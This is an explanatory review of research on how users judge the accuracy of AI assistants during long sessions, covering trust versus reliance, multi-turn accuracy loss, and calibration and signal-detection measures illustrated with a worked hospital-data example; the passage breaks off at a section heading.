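# How users judge the accuracy of AI assistant outputs in long interactive sessions

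## What users judge when they judge an assistant's accuracy

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests written in ordinary language. Many people work with one assistant on the same project for hours or weeks, and they form beliefs about how often it is right. These beliefs affect what they check. For example, a user who thinks the assistant nearly always gets spreadsheet formulas right will stop testing them. Researchers in psychology, human factors and computer science study how such beliefs arise and whether they are correct. The main obstacle for both researchers and users is that nobody verifies most answers.

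A session is a continuous stretch of work in which requests and answers build on each other. For example, an analyst might spend an afternoon working with an assistant on a hospital's admissions records. She asks it to join three files, remove duplicates, compute the average length of stay on each ward and fit a model that predicts readmission. By the end she has forty answers. She can see that the code ran and that the averages fall between two and nine days, as she expected. But the join dropped every patient whose identifier begins with a zero, because one file stored the identifiers as numbers, and the column she takes for the discharge date holds the date on which a clerk closed the file. She would find these errors only by looking for them, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to.

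*MUSE* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising AI agents that do data analysis, found that the agents' most frequent recurring mistake was assuming, without checking, what the tables and columns contained (56%, compared with 16% for failing to inspect missing data). Participants tended to act on the tool's warnings when a fix was obvious. They more often left warnings about the meaning of the data unresolved, even though mistakes of this kind were the most common.

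*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes analysts checking an output by comparing it with the result they expected. This catches implausible errors, such as an average stay of 400 days, but misses plausible ones, such as an average of 5.1 days that should be 5.8. One participant in *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) aimed to verify everything but admitted that this was "not always possible or feasible".

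### Belief, trust and reliance

If a colleague asks the analyst whether the assistant is any good, her answer could be about any of four things. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

An item judgement is a user's belief about whether one particular answer is correct, such as the average for ward 6. An overall judgement is her belief about how often the assistant is correct, across the session or in general. Stated trust is how far she says she trusts the assistant when asked, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is whether she acts on an answer, for example by putting the ward 6 figure in her report. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. To detect either, a researcher needs the ground truth, which is an independently established correct answer to compare with the output.

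Item judgements and the overall judgement should be consistent. If the analyst gives each of forty answers a 90% chance of being correct, she should expect about 36 correct answers. But she may not do the sum, and her overall impression may come from the few answers she remembers best. It is also unclear what she should count as correct. Suppose the sixth answer was the faulty join, and the assistant computed everything afterwards faithfully from the faulty table. The assistant got 39 of 40 answers right given the inputs it had, but it may have got only the first five right when scored against the hospital's real figures. Both are defensible readings of "how often is it right?", and we cannot tell from a survey that asks for a percentage which one the respondent had in mind.

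Users' trust in an assistant can also differ from their reliance on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) repeats Lee and See's standard definition of trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change reliance without changing trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that varies case by case. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers put them off asking a person. Their reliance therefore reflected convenience at least as much as how accurate they thought AI was.

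The everyday use of "trust" blurs the distinction further. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use a web-browsing agent. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." The participant's item judgement was doubtful at best, and they used "trust" to mean going ahead anyway.

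Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to what users believe. An interaction log, which records prompts, answers, edits and other actions as they happen, shows some of users' reliance on the assistant. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records contain what users say next and little about their private beliefs or later decisions. When an assistant fails and the user gives no overt sign of noticing (an invisible failure), the log doesn't show whether the user was fooled or saw the fault and moved on.

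Three ideas from research on older kinds of automation still organise the field. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information. Algorithm aversion, a term from 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, is the opposite failing, in which people use an algorithm less after seeing it err, sometimes less than its record warrants. Trust calibration, which Lee and See adopted from earlier researchers in 2004, is the process by which users adjust their trust in a system to what they observe of it, ideally until their trust matches what the system can do. In work on AI answers, "calibration" has a narrower meaning, which is how closely users' confidence in answers matches how often those answers are correct. It differs from discrimination, which is having more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones.

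### Cues and outcomes

Users base their beliefs about whether an answer is correct on cues and outcomes. Cues are features of the answer itself, such as fluent prose, a confident tone or a lot of detail. Outcomes are events that bear on whether the answer was right, such as a test passing or a figure failing to match a hospital's published return. Information about outcomes that reaches the user after an answer is called feedback. Users get cues with every answer, without any effort, but outcomes are much scarcer.

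*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that people who cannot verify an answer have to rely on what they can observe. Those observations may mislead them. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged finished answers from the browser agent using different summaries. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The sample was small and the tasks differed between the designs, so the exact gap means little, but the participants' explanations also suggest that seeing the agent's steps can mislead people.

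Users often can't correct such errors because they never find out whether the answer was right. Nobody will recompute the ward 6 average, for example. Other outcomes come too late to help. If the hospital's return appears in three months, the analyst will hardly remember which of forty answers produced the figure that doesn't match. Even an outcome that arrives on time can be ambiguous, as the best recent experiment shows.

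In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The code had to pass automatic checks, which participants were told covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but still passed. For instance, one program that was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Of 71 such defects with a usable result, 43 remained in the code participants submitted. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

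In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did some checking beyond the compulsory step. The checks were often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant. Participants thought a passed check established more than it did, which is an easy mistake to make when the code also looks competent.

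Sometimes a task has no single correct answer against which users can judge the output. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. Ticket prices also varied by day, and of the three people who noticed this variation, one wanted to use the average price, one the maximum, and one only weekend prices. In another task, one of these three received five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". People revised their idea of a correct result as they worked, and to an observer, a revised goal can look much like a mistake by the assistant.

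Users must also credit an outcome to someone. Kim and colleagues had 157 participants plan a course schedule with a human adviser. The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but when an AI system visibly caught those errors, trust in the AI did not rise. Each participant saw a single interaction and never operated the AI, so the result applies only loosely to people who use an assistant themselves over a long session. It does suggest that a success can leave a user's overall judgement unchanged. Users do respond to clear outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that, over five conversations, people came to rely more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones only when the experimenters revealed the right answers.

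### What a long session adds

In a session, later answers depend on earlier ones. If a result rests on ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A user who correctly judges each step "almost certainly fine" can still badly overestimate the chance that the result is right.

Errors also spread to work that was previously sound. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, put 542 programming tasks through eight rounds of requests and reran the original tests after every round. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had once been correct. Most of the six models were already old by 2026. The strongest models of early 2026 did not escape the problem in Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt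 Your Documents When You Delegate*, who had models make an edit to a document and then reverse it, over and over. A perfect editor would return the original. After twenty steps the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, through errors that were rare, severe and silent. (Python code was the exception: 17 of 19 models handled it without loss.)

Early performance was a poor predictor of later performance. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two steps, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty, so a user who compared them only in a short trial would have judged them about equal.

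Users also change during a session. They tire of checking, and they relax when the assistant does well. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A visible failure restores attention, perhaps briefly. In their experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure is only suggestive because it comes from six people. Participants showed no sign of tiring. They fixed more defects in the second half (51%) than in the first (28%), though they had seen their first-half results in between. Six short tasks may be too few to tire anyone.

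An assistant's own accuracy can also change as a conversation proceeds. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions from standard tests into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. For example, the first message might ask how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and a later one might add that two of his snowballs melt every fifteen minutes. Fifteen models averaged about 90% on the complete instructions and about 65% when the pieces came separately. When one message contained all the pieces, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts and then build on the premature answer. Their best attempts worsened only moderately, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

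Newer models lose less accuracy in multi-message conversations. When Laban's team re-tested with newer models, the average proportional loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). Li, Li and colleagues used the same method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) and measured losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Training can also reduce the loss, as Chen, Wu and Leskovec showed in *Found in Conversation* (2026) by training small models to recover 92–100% of their single-message performance.

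Researchers disagree about why assistants fail in multi-turn conversations. Li and colleagues replayed conversations with the assistant's earlier replies blanked out. On tasks with a right-or-wrong score, about half of the failed conversations then succeeded, though 15% of the successful ones failed. This suggests that the assistant's own replies cause some of the failures, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found a partial recovery on mathematics problems. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. The dispute matters to users because they can correct a misreading by restating the request. In the 2025 experiments, a final message that restated everything raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks, still short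 of its 93% with complete instructions.

Accuracy can drop early in a conversation rather than declining gradually. Laban and colleagues found the drop already present in conversations of two messages, and splitting the instructions into more pieces made little further difference. The evidence on the effect of length itself is mixed. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, Claude-4-Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in later turns as the text accumulated, while GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro held fairly steady. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 points on the opening question to 59.0 on the follow-ups.

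These tests were all much shorter than an afternoon, and most used simulated users. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the 2025 study, scores each model on its best attempt in a conversation and suggests that real losses are probably larger. Losses could also be smaller when a person notices that the conversation has gone wrong and starts over, which the simulated users never did. The analyst's first requests that afternoon were probably her most self-contained, so if she settled on an overall judgement in the first half hour, she would be basing it on the assistant's easiest work.

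## How studies measure whether users' judgements are right

Suppose the hospital analyst has 50 pairs of admission records, and the two records in each pair may belong to the same patient. For each pair, the assistant suggests either merging the records or keeping them apart, and she accepts the suggestion or does the opposite. A clerk later checks every pair against the paper files, which serve as the ground truth, and finds that 40 of the 50 suggestions were right. The analyst had accepted 38 of the 40 right suggestions and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. When a colleague asks how often the assistant is right, she says 90% of the time.

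She overestimated the assistant's overall accuracy by ten points and accepted most of its mistakes. But 41 of her 50 decisions were correct, one more than if she had accepted everything. Researchers have a different measure for each of these results, and whether she judged the assistant well depends on which matters most.

### How far confidence is from accuracy

The bias of a user's overall judgement is the accuracy they think the assistant has minus its actual accuracy. The analyst's bias is 90% − 80% = +10 points, and the plus sign means that she overestimates the assistant. Measuring bias takes only one question per user, so it suits surveys. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) did the same subtraction for people's estimates of their own scores. Their 246 participants answered 20 law-school admission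 problems with ChatGPT's help and, on average, overestimated the number they had got right by four.

The measured bias in users' judgements depends on which answers the researcher scores. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's answers and asked how likely each one was to be correct. They chose trivia questions so that the model's own confidence ranged evenly from low to high. As a result, GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions they chose from. A participant who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have matched the model's accuracy on the larger set but been 22 points overconfident in the experiment.

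Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving a bias of zero. To detect this, researchers need item judgements. Suppose the analyst had rated each suggestion as she went, giving 95% to each of the 45 she accepted and 45% to each of the five she rejected. (These ratings average 90%, the same as her overall judgement, though nothing guarantees such a match in practice.) Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

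ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Of the 45 suggestions she rated at 95%, 38 (84.4%) were right, a gap of 10.6 points. Of the five she rated at 45%, two (40%) were right, a gap of 5 points. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.10.

ECE doesn't show whether a user is overconfident or underconfident, because it treats gaps in both directions the same way. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also report an overconfidence error, which includes only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by that group's confidence. The analyst's overconfidence error is 0.09.

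ECE is also unreliable when computed for a single person. If a perfectly calibrated user gives each of five answers an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 80% by about 13 percentage points on average, through chance alone. Each participant in the Steyvers experiments rated only 40 answers, so the researchers pooled everyone's ratings before computing ECE. But in pooled data, one person's overconfidence can offset another's underconfidence.

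The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Each suggestion that the analyst rated at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total if it was right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it was wrong. Her score is 0.153. People get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, so researchers can pay participants based on their scores without encouraging them to exaggerate.

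### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A colleague might rate each of the same 50 suggestions at 80%. Exactly 80% were right, so his bias and ECE are both zero and he is perfectly calibrated. But his ratings have no discrimination, because they are the same for right and wrong suggestions. If he has time to recheck ten suggestions, his ratings don't help him choose which ten.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many right and wrong answers a user would accept at every possible confidence threshold. The area under it has a simpler meaning. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, AUC is the chance that the user gave the right one more confidence, counting a tie as half:

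AUC = (pairs where the right answer got more confidence + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

With 40 right and 10 wrong suggestions, there are 400 ways to pair a right one with a wrong one. The analyst gave the right suggestion more confidence in 114 pairs, less in 14, and the same in 272. If each tie counts as half, her AUC is (114 + 136) ÷ 400 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How ties are counted matters because ratings this coarse produce many of them. The formula that Steyvers et al. print gives ties no credit, so taken literally, it would give the colleague who always says 80% a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

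Different ways of rating the same 50 suggestions show how far the measures can diverge:

| Ratings | Bias (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst: 95% if accepted, 45% if rejected | +10 | 0.10 | 0.153 | 0.625 |
| 80% for every suggestion | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 100% for a random half and 60% for the rest (20 right in each) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.5 |
| 60% for every right suggestion, 50% for every wrong one | −22 | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1.0 |

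A user who gave 60% to the right suggestions and 50% to the wrong ones would have the worst calibration in the table, but she could find every mistake by rechecking the suggestions she had rated at 50%. Her Brier score would still be worse than that of the user who always says 80%, whose ratings can't help him find any mistakes. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and her poor calibration outweighs her perfect discrimination. AUC is more useful for deciding which suggestions to check, while bias may be enough for deciding whether to use the assistant at all.

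AI models' ratings of their own answers show the same split between calibration and discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites studies in which models' calibration and discrimination correlate only weakly. In its example, a model with poor discrimination would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

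### Comparing users with the model

Steyvers and colleagues studied how much of a model's own information about its reliability reaches the user. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. For short answers, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the model's answer and explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

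The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The researchers assess it by comparing the ECE of each. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. For example, with GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, ECE was 0.264 for people and 0.104 for the model, while AUC was 0.589 for people and 0.751 for the model, so both gaps were about 0.16. In the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers describes the calibration gap as a disconnect between "what LLMs know and what people think they know".

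Both gaps compare users with the model, so a gap of zero would mean only that users do as well as the model. The calibration gap can also be small when users and the model make opposite errors, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. With GPT-4o, ECE was similar for people (0.165) and the model (0.141), but the overconfidence error was 0.084 for people and only 0.008 for the model. The model's miscalibration was nearly all underconfidence, while people often trusted its answers too much. Chat assistants also don't usually display their internal probabilities, so a researcher with only a record of an ordinary session can't compute either gap.

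### What users accept and reject

Many studies record what people do instead of asking how confident they are. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the user accepts. The analyst accepted 7 of 10, a rate of 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that the user rejects. She rejected 2 of 40, a rate of 5%. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had an over-reliance rate of 61%, because 43 of 71 silent defects stayed in their code.

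Over-reliance and under-reliance rates are each misleading alone. For example, a user who rejects every output has an over-reliance rate of zero. Yet of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, 13 report over-reliance and only eight report under-reliance.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates. It assumes that each suggestion gives the user some impression of correctness. Right suggestions make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and she accepts whatever exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to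 AI advice by counting the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For the analyst, H = 0.95 and F = 0.70, so z(H) = 1.645 and z(F) = 0.524. Her d′ is about 1.12, which means that she has some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If it were zero, she would have accepted both equally often. Her c is about −1.08, and the negative value means that she leans towards accepting suggestions.

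The sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as a hit. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well job candidates work with AI and count catching an error as a hit. Under their definition, the analyst's d′ is the same but her c is +1.08.

Peh and colleagues treat over-reliance as too lenient a criterion, but whether a criterion is too lenient depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. If the analyst only wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, her best criterion is the logarithm of the odds that a suggestion is wrong, divided by d′. With 10 wrong suggestions for every 40 right, that is ln(0.25) ÷ 1.12, or about −1.24. She should therefore accept slightly more suggestions than she does, even though she already accepts 70% of the wrong ones. If mistakenly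 merging two patients' records does four times as much harm as rejecting a good suggestion, her best criterion becomes zero, and she would accept about 28 of the 40 right suggestions and three of the ten wrong ones. A high over-reliance rate therefore shows that errors are getting through, but it isn't enough to show that the user's judgement is at fault.

A single score may not show whether people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect or just became more willing to accept advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised people's "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), so the gain must have come from participants accepting more of the correct advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped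 people tell correct advice from incorrect.

These figures are also imprecise when an assistant makes few mistakes, so researchers must observe users of a more accurate assistant for longer to learn how well they catch its errors. The analyst accepted seven of ten wrong suggestions, and the 95% confidence interval for her over-reliance rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Her d′ would have been 0.80 if she had accepted eight and 1.39 if she had accepted six. If she had accepted all ten, the formula would have given no finite value, and researchers would have had to adjust the rate, for example by adding half a case to each count.

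### Separating persuasion from agreement

The analyst may have accepted a wrong suggestion because the assistant talked her out of the right answer, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. Acceptance rates don't distinguish these cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases where the first answer already matched the advice and compute two proportions from the rest:

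Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched to correct advice ÷ cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept her correct answer ÷ cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Together, these make up what Schemmer and colleagues call the appropriateness of reliance, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

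Suppose the analyst had written down her own decision about each pair before seeing the suggestion. Of the 40 pairs with right suggestions, she first decided wrongly on 10 and switched on 8 of those, so her RAIR is 0.80. Of the 10 pairs with wrong suggestions, she first decided correctly on 4 and kept her decision on 3 of those, so her RSR is 0.75. Of the seven wrong suggestions she accepted, only one changed her decision, and the other six matched what she had already decided. The same acceptance figures would fit an analyst who first decided correctly on all 10 pairs with wrong suggestions and then switched on seven, for an RSR of 0.30. Both analysts have an over-reliance rate of 70%, but the first would have avoided only one of her seven errors by working alone, while the second would have avoided all seven.

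In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people appeared to agree with correct advice more often when they saw it alongside the faces than when they had to give their own answer first. But in 89% of the correct-advice cases, people's own first answer already matched the AI's. Once the researchers accounted for these matches, the result reversed, and agreement was higher among the people who had answered first.

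RAIR and RSR are easy to misread separately. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But a RAIR of 30% means that people also kept their own answer 70% of the time when they were wrong and the advice was right. Keeping their first answer at nearly the same rate in both situations looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell right advice from wrong. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR fell only slightly, to 69%, so explanations may have made people a little better at choosing when to switch.

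Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance to switch in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and rejected its incorrect advice 80% of the time. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong preference for one's own answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a shift in the opposite direction, towards accepting both good and bad advice. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

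Researchers also use simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. With the first set of initial decisions above, the analyst's agreement fraction is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90 and her switch fraction is 9 ÷ 14 = 0.64. Neither fraction depends on whether the system was right, so neither can show whether she was wise to agree.

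Researchers have not settled on what level of reliance is appropriate. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but adds that the literature doesn't define the term well. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The analyst meets this definition even though she accepted most of the assistant's mistakes. She made 41 correct decisions with the assistant, compared with 34 on her own and 40 for the assistant alone.

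The two-step method also changes the behaviour it measures, because writing down an answer first makes people think about the question, a step users of an assistant often skip, and gives them a position to defend. The method suits a yes-or-no decision about two records much better than a request for 200 lines of code, where the user may have no answer to compare with the assistant's. Experimenters also need plenty of wrong advice to estimate RSR. The hotel-review system was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that its advice was right on only eight of the 16 each person saw.

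### Trust ratings and the beliefs behind acceptance

Many studies measure stated trust by asking people how much they agree with statements on a Likert scale. Schemmer and colleagues averaged four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People may agree that an assistant means well and still doubt its arithmetic. A score of 5 out of 7 also doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so a researcher can't subtract the assistant's actual accuracy from it to find a bias. Each person gives only one rating for the whole system, so the rating can't show whether they distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although people with explanations switched to correct advice noticeably more often.

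Trust ratings have some relation to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Those who reported more trust followed the system more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Even if this figure is right, trust ratings account for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system. The figure also needs caution because the paper reports negative correlations within each of its three experimental groups. These are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, since the groups differed in neither trust nor reliance.

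Acceptance is closer to what matters in practice, but it measures belief imperfectly. Suppose the analyst had been only 60% sure of each of the 45 suggestions she accepted, and accepted them because she thought they were more likely right than wrong. Her acceptance rates and d′ would be the same, but her average confidence would be 58.5% instead of 90%. She would be underestimating the assistant's accuracy by more than 21 points while accepting nearly everything it suggested.

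Users may also reject an AI's answer without believing it is wrong. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues could either use the AI's verdict or "do more research". They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Those who declined could explain that the AI was wrong or that they needed more information, and someone who needs more information may well think the AI is probably right. Counting every refusal of a correct verdict as a belief that it was wrong would overstate how often people misjudged the AI.

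Studies can ask users what they believe and separately record what they do. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people decided whether to use an AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated the AI's future correctness from 0 to 100. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the rating did not change. Some people may have learned nothing from the outcome. Others may have changed their minds by a point or two without moving the slider, or rounded to the nearest ten. A stated percentage is therefore better than a trust score for measuring calibration, but it can miss small changes in belief.

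### Applying the measures to a long session

Nearly all of these measures come from experiments with short, separate questions that have known answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 studies, 20 of which had novice participants. According to the review, most studies use fixed measures for each interaction and rarely track how reliance develops over time.

The formulas are harder to apply to a working session. No clerk checks the answers, and the analyst may accept half of one and rewrite the rest, which is neither acceptance nor rejection. The faulty join also makes errors hard to count, because a researcher could treat the answers built on it as one missed error or as many.

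A figure for the whole session can also hide a change within it. Suppose five of the ten wrong suggestions came in the first hour and five in the last, and the analyst caught three of the early ones and none of the late ones. Her over-reliance rate would still be 0.70 and her d′ 1.12, the same as if she had checked with equal care all afternoon.

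## What makes a single answer seem correct in experiments

Suppose the assistant tells the hospital analyst that patients on ward 6 stay 5.1 days on average. It could add a paragraph of explanation, link to a source, admit that it isn't sure or open with a cheerful remark. Each of these could change whether she believes the figure without changing whether it is right. Experimenters vary such features on questions with known answers and measure how people's item judgements change. A feature that raises confidence equally in right and wrong answers doesn't improve users' discrimination.

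### Length, explanations and warmth

In the second round of experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people judged answers that came with a long explanation, a short one, or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance.

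The researchers conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of quality, but lack of knowledge may explain the results equally well. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Someone who knew the subject might have found the flaw in a 115-word argument. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest, but self-ratings are weak evidence of expertise.

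*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources together. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answer came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Nobody learned which answers were right. The share of participants who gave the same answer as Theta was as follows:

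| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to be more plausible.

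Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the study found no reliable difference between the two increases, so it does not establish that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the criterion c calculated from these averages moved from −0.61 to −0.86 with an explanation, which indicates a stronger bias towards accepting Theta's answers. Explanations also made people more confident in their own final answers, whether or not Theta was right.

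A friendly tone may work the same way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that got three of them right. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start and emojis and emotional words added. After adjusting for differences between people and between questions, the researchers found that warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer.

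With a warm tone, the estimated odds of people agreeing with the chatbot were about 1.9 times higher when its answer was right and 2.1 times higher when it was wrong. The paper treats this as an effect on wrong answers in particular, because the result for right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057, compared with .030 for wrong answers). A simpler reading is that warmth made people agree more with whatever the chatbot told them. That is uncertain too, because the effect across all answers together also missed the threshold (p = .077), and warmth had no measurable effect on how many questions people got right. The difference in tone was also mild, with participants rating the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned tone,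 and four of them saw its cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

### Sources, contradictions and stated uncertainty

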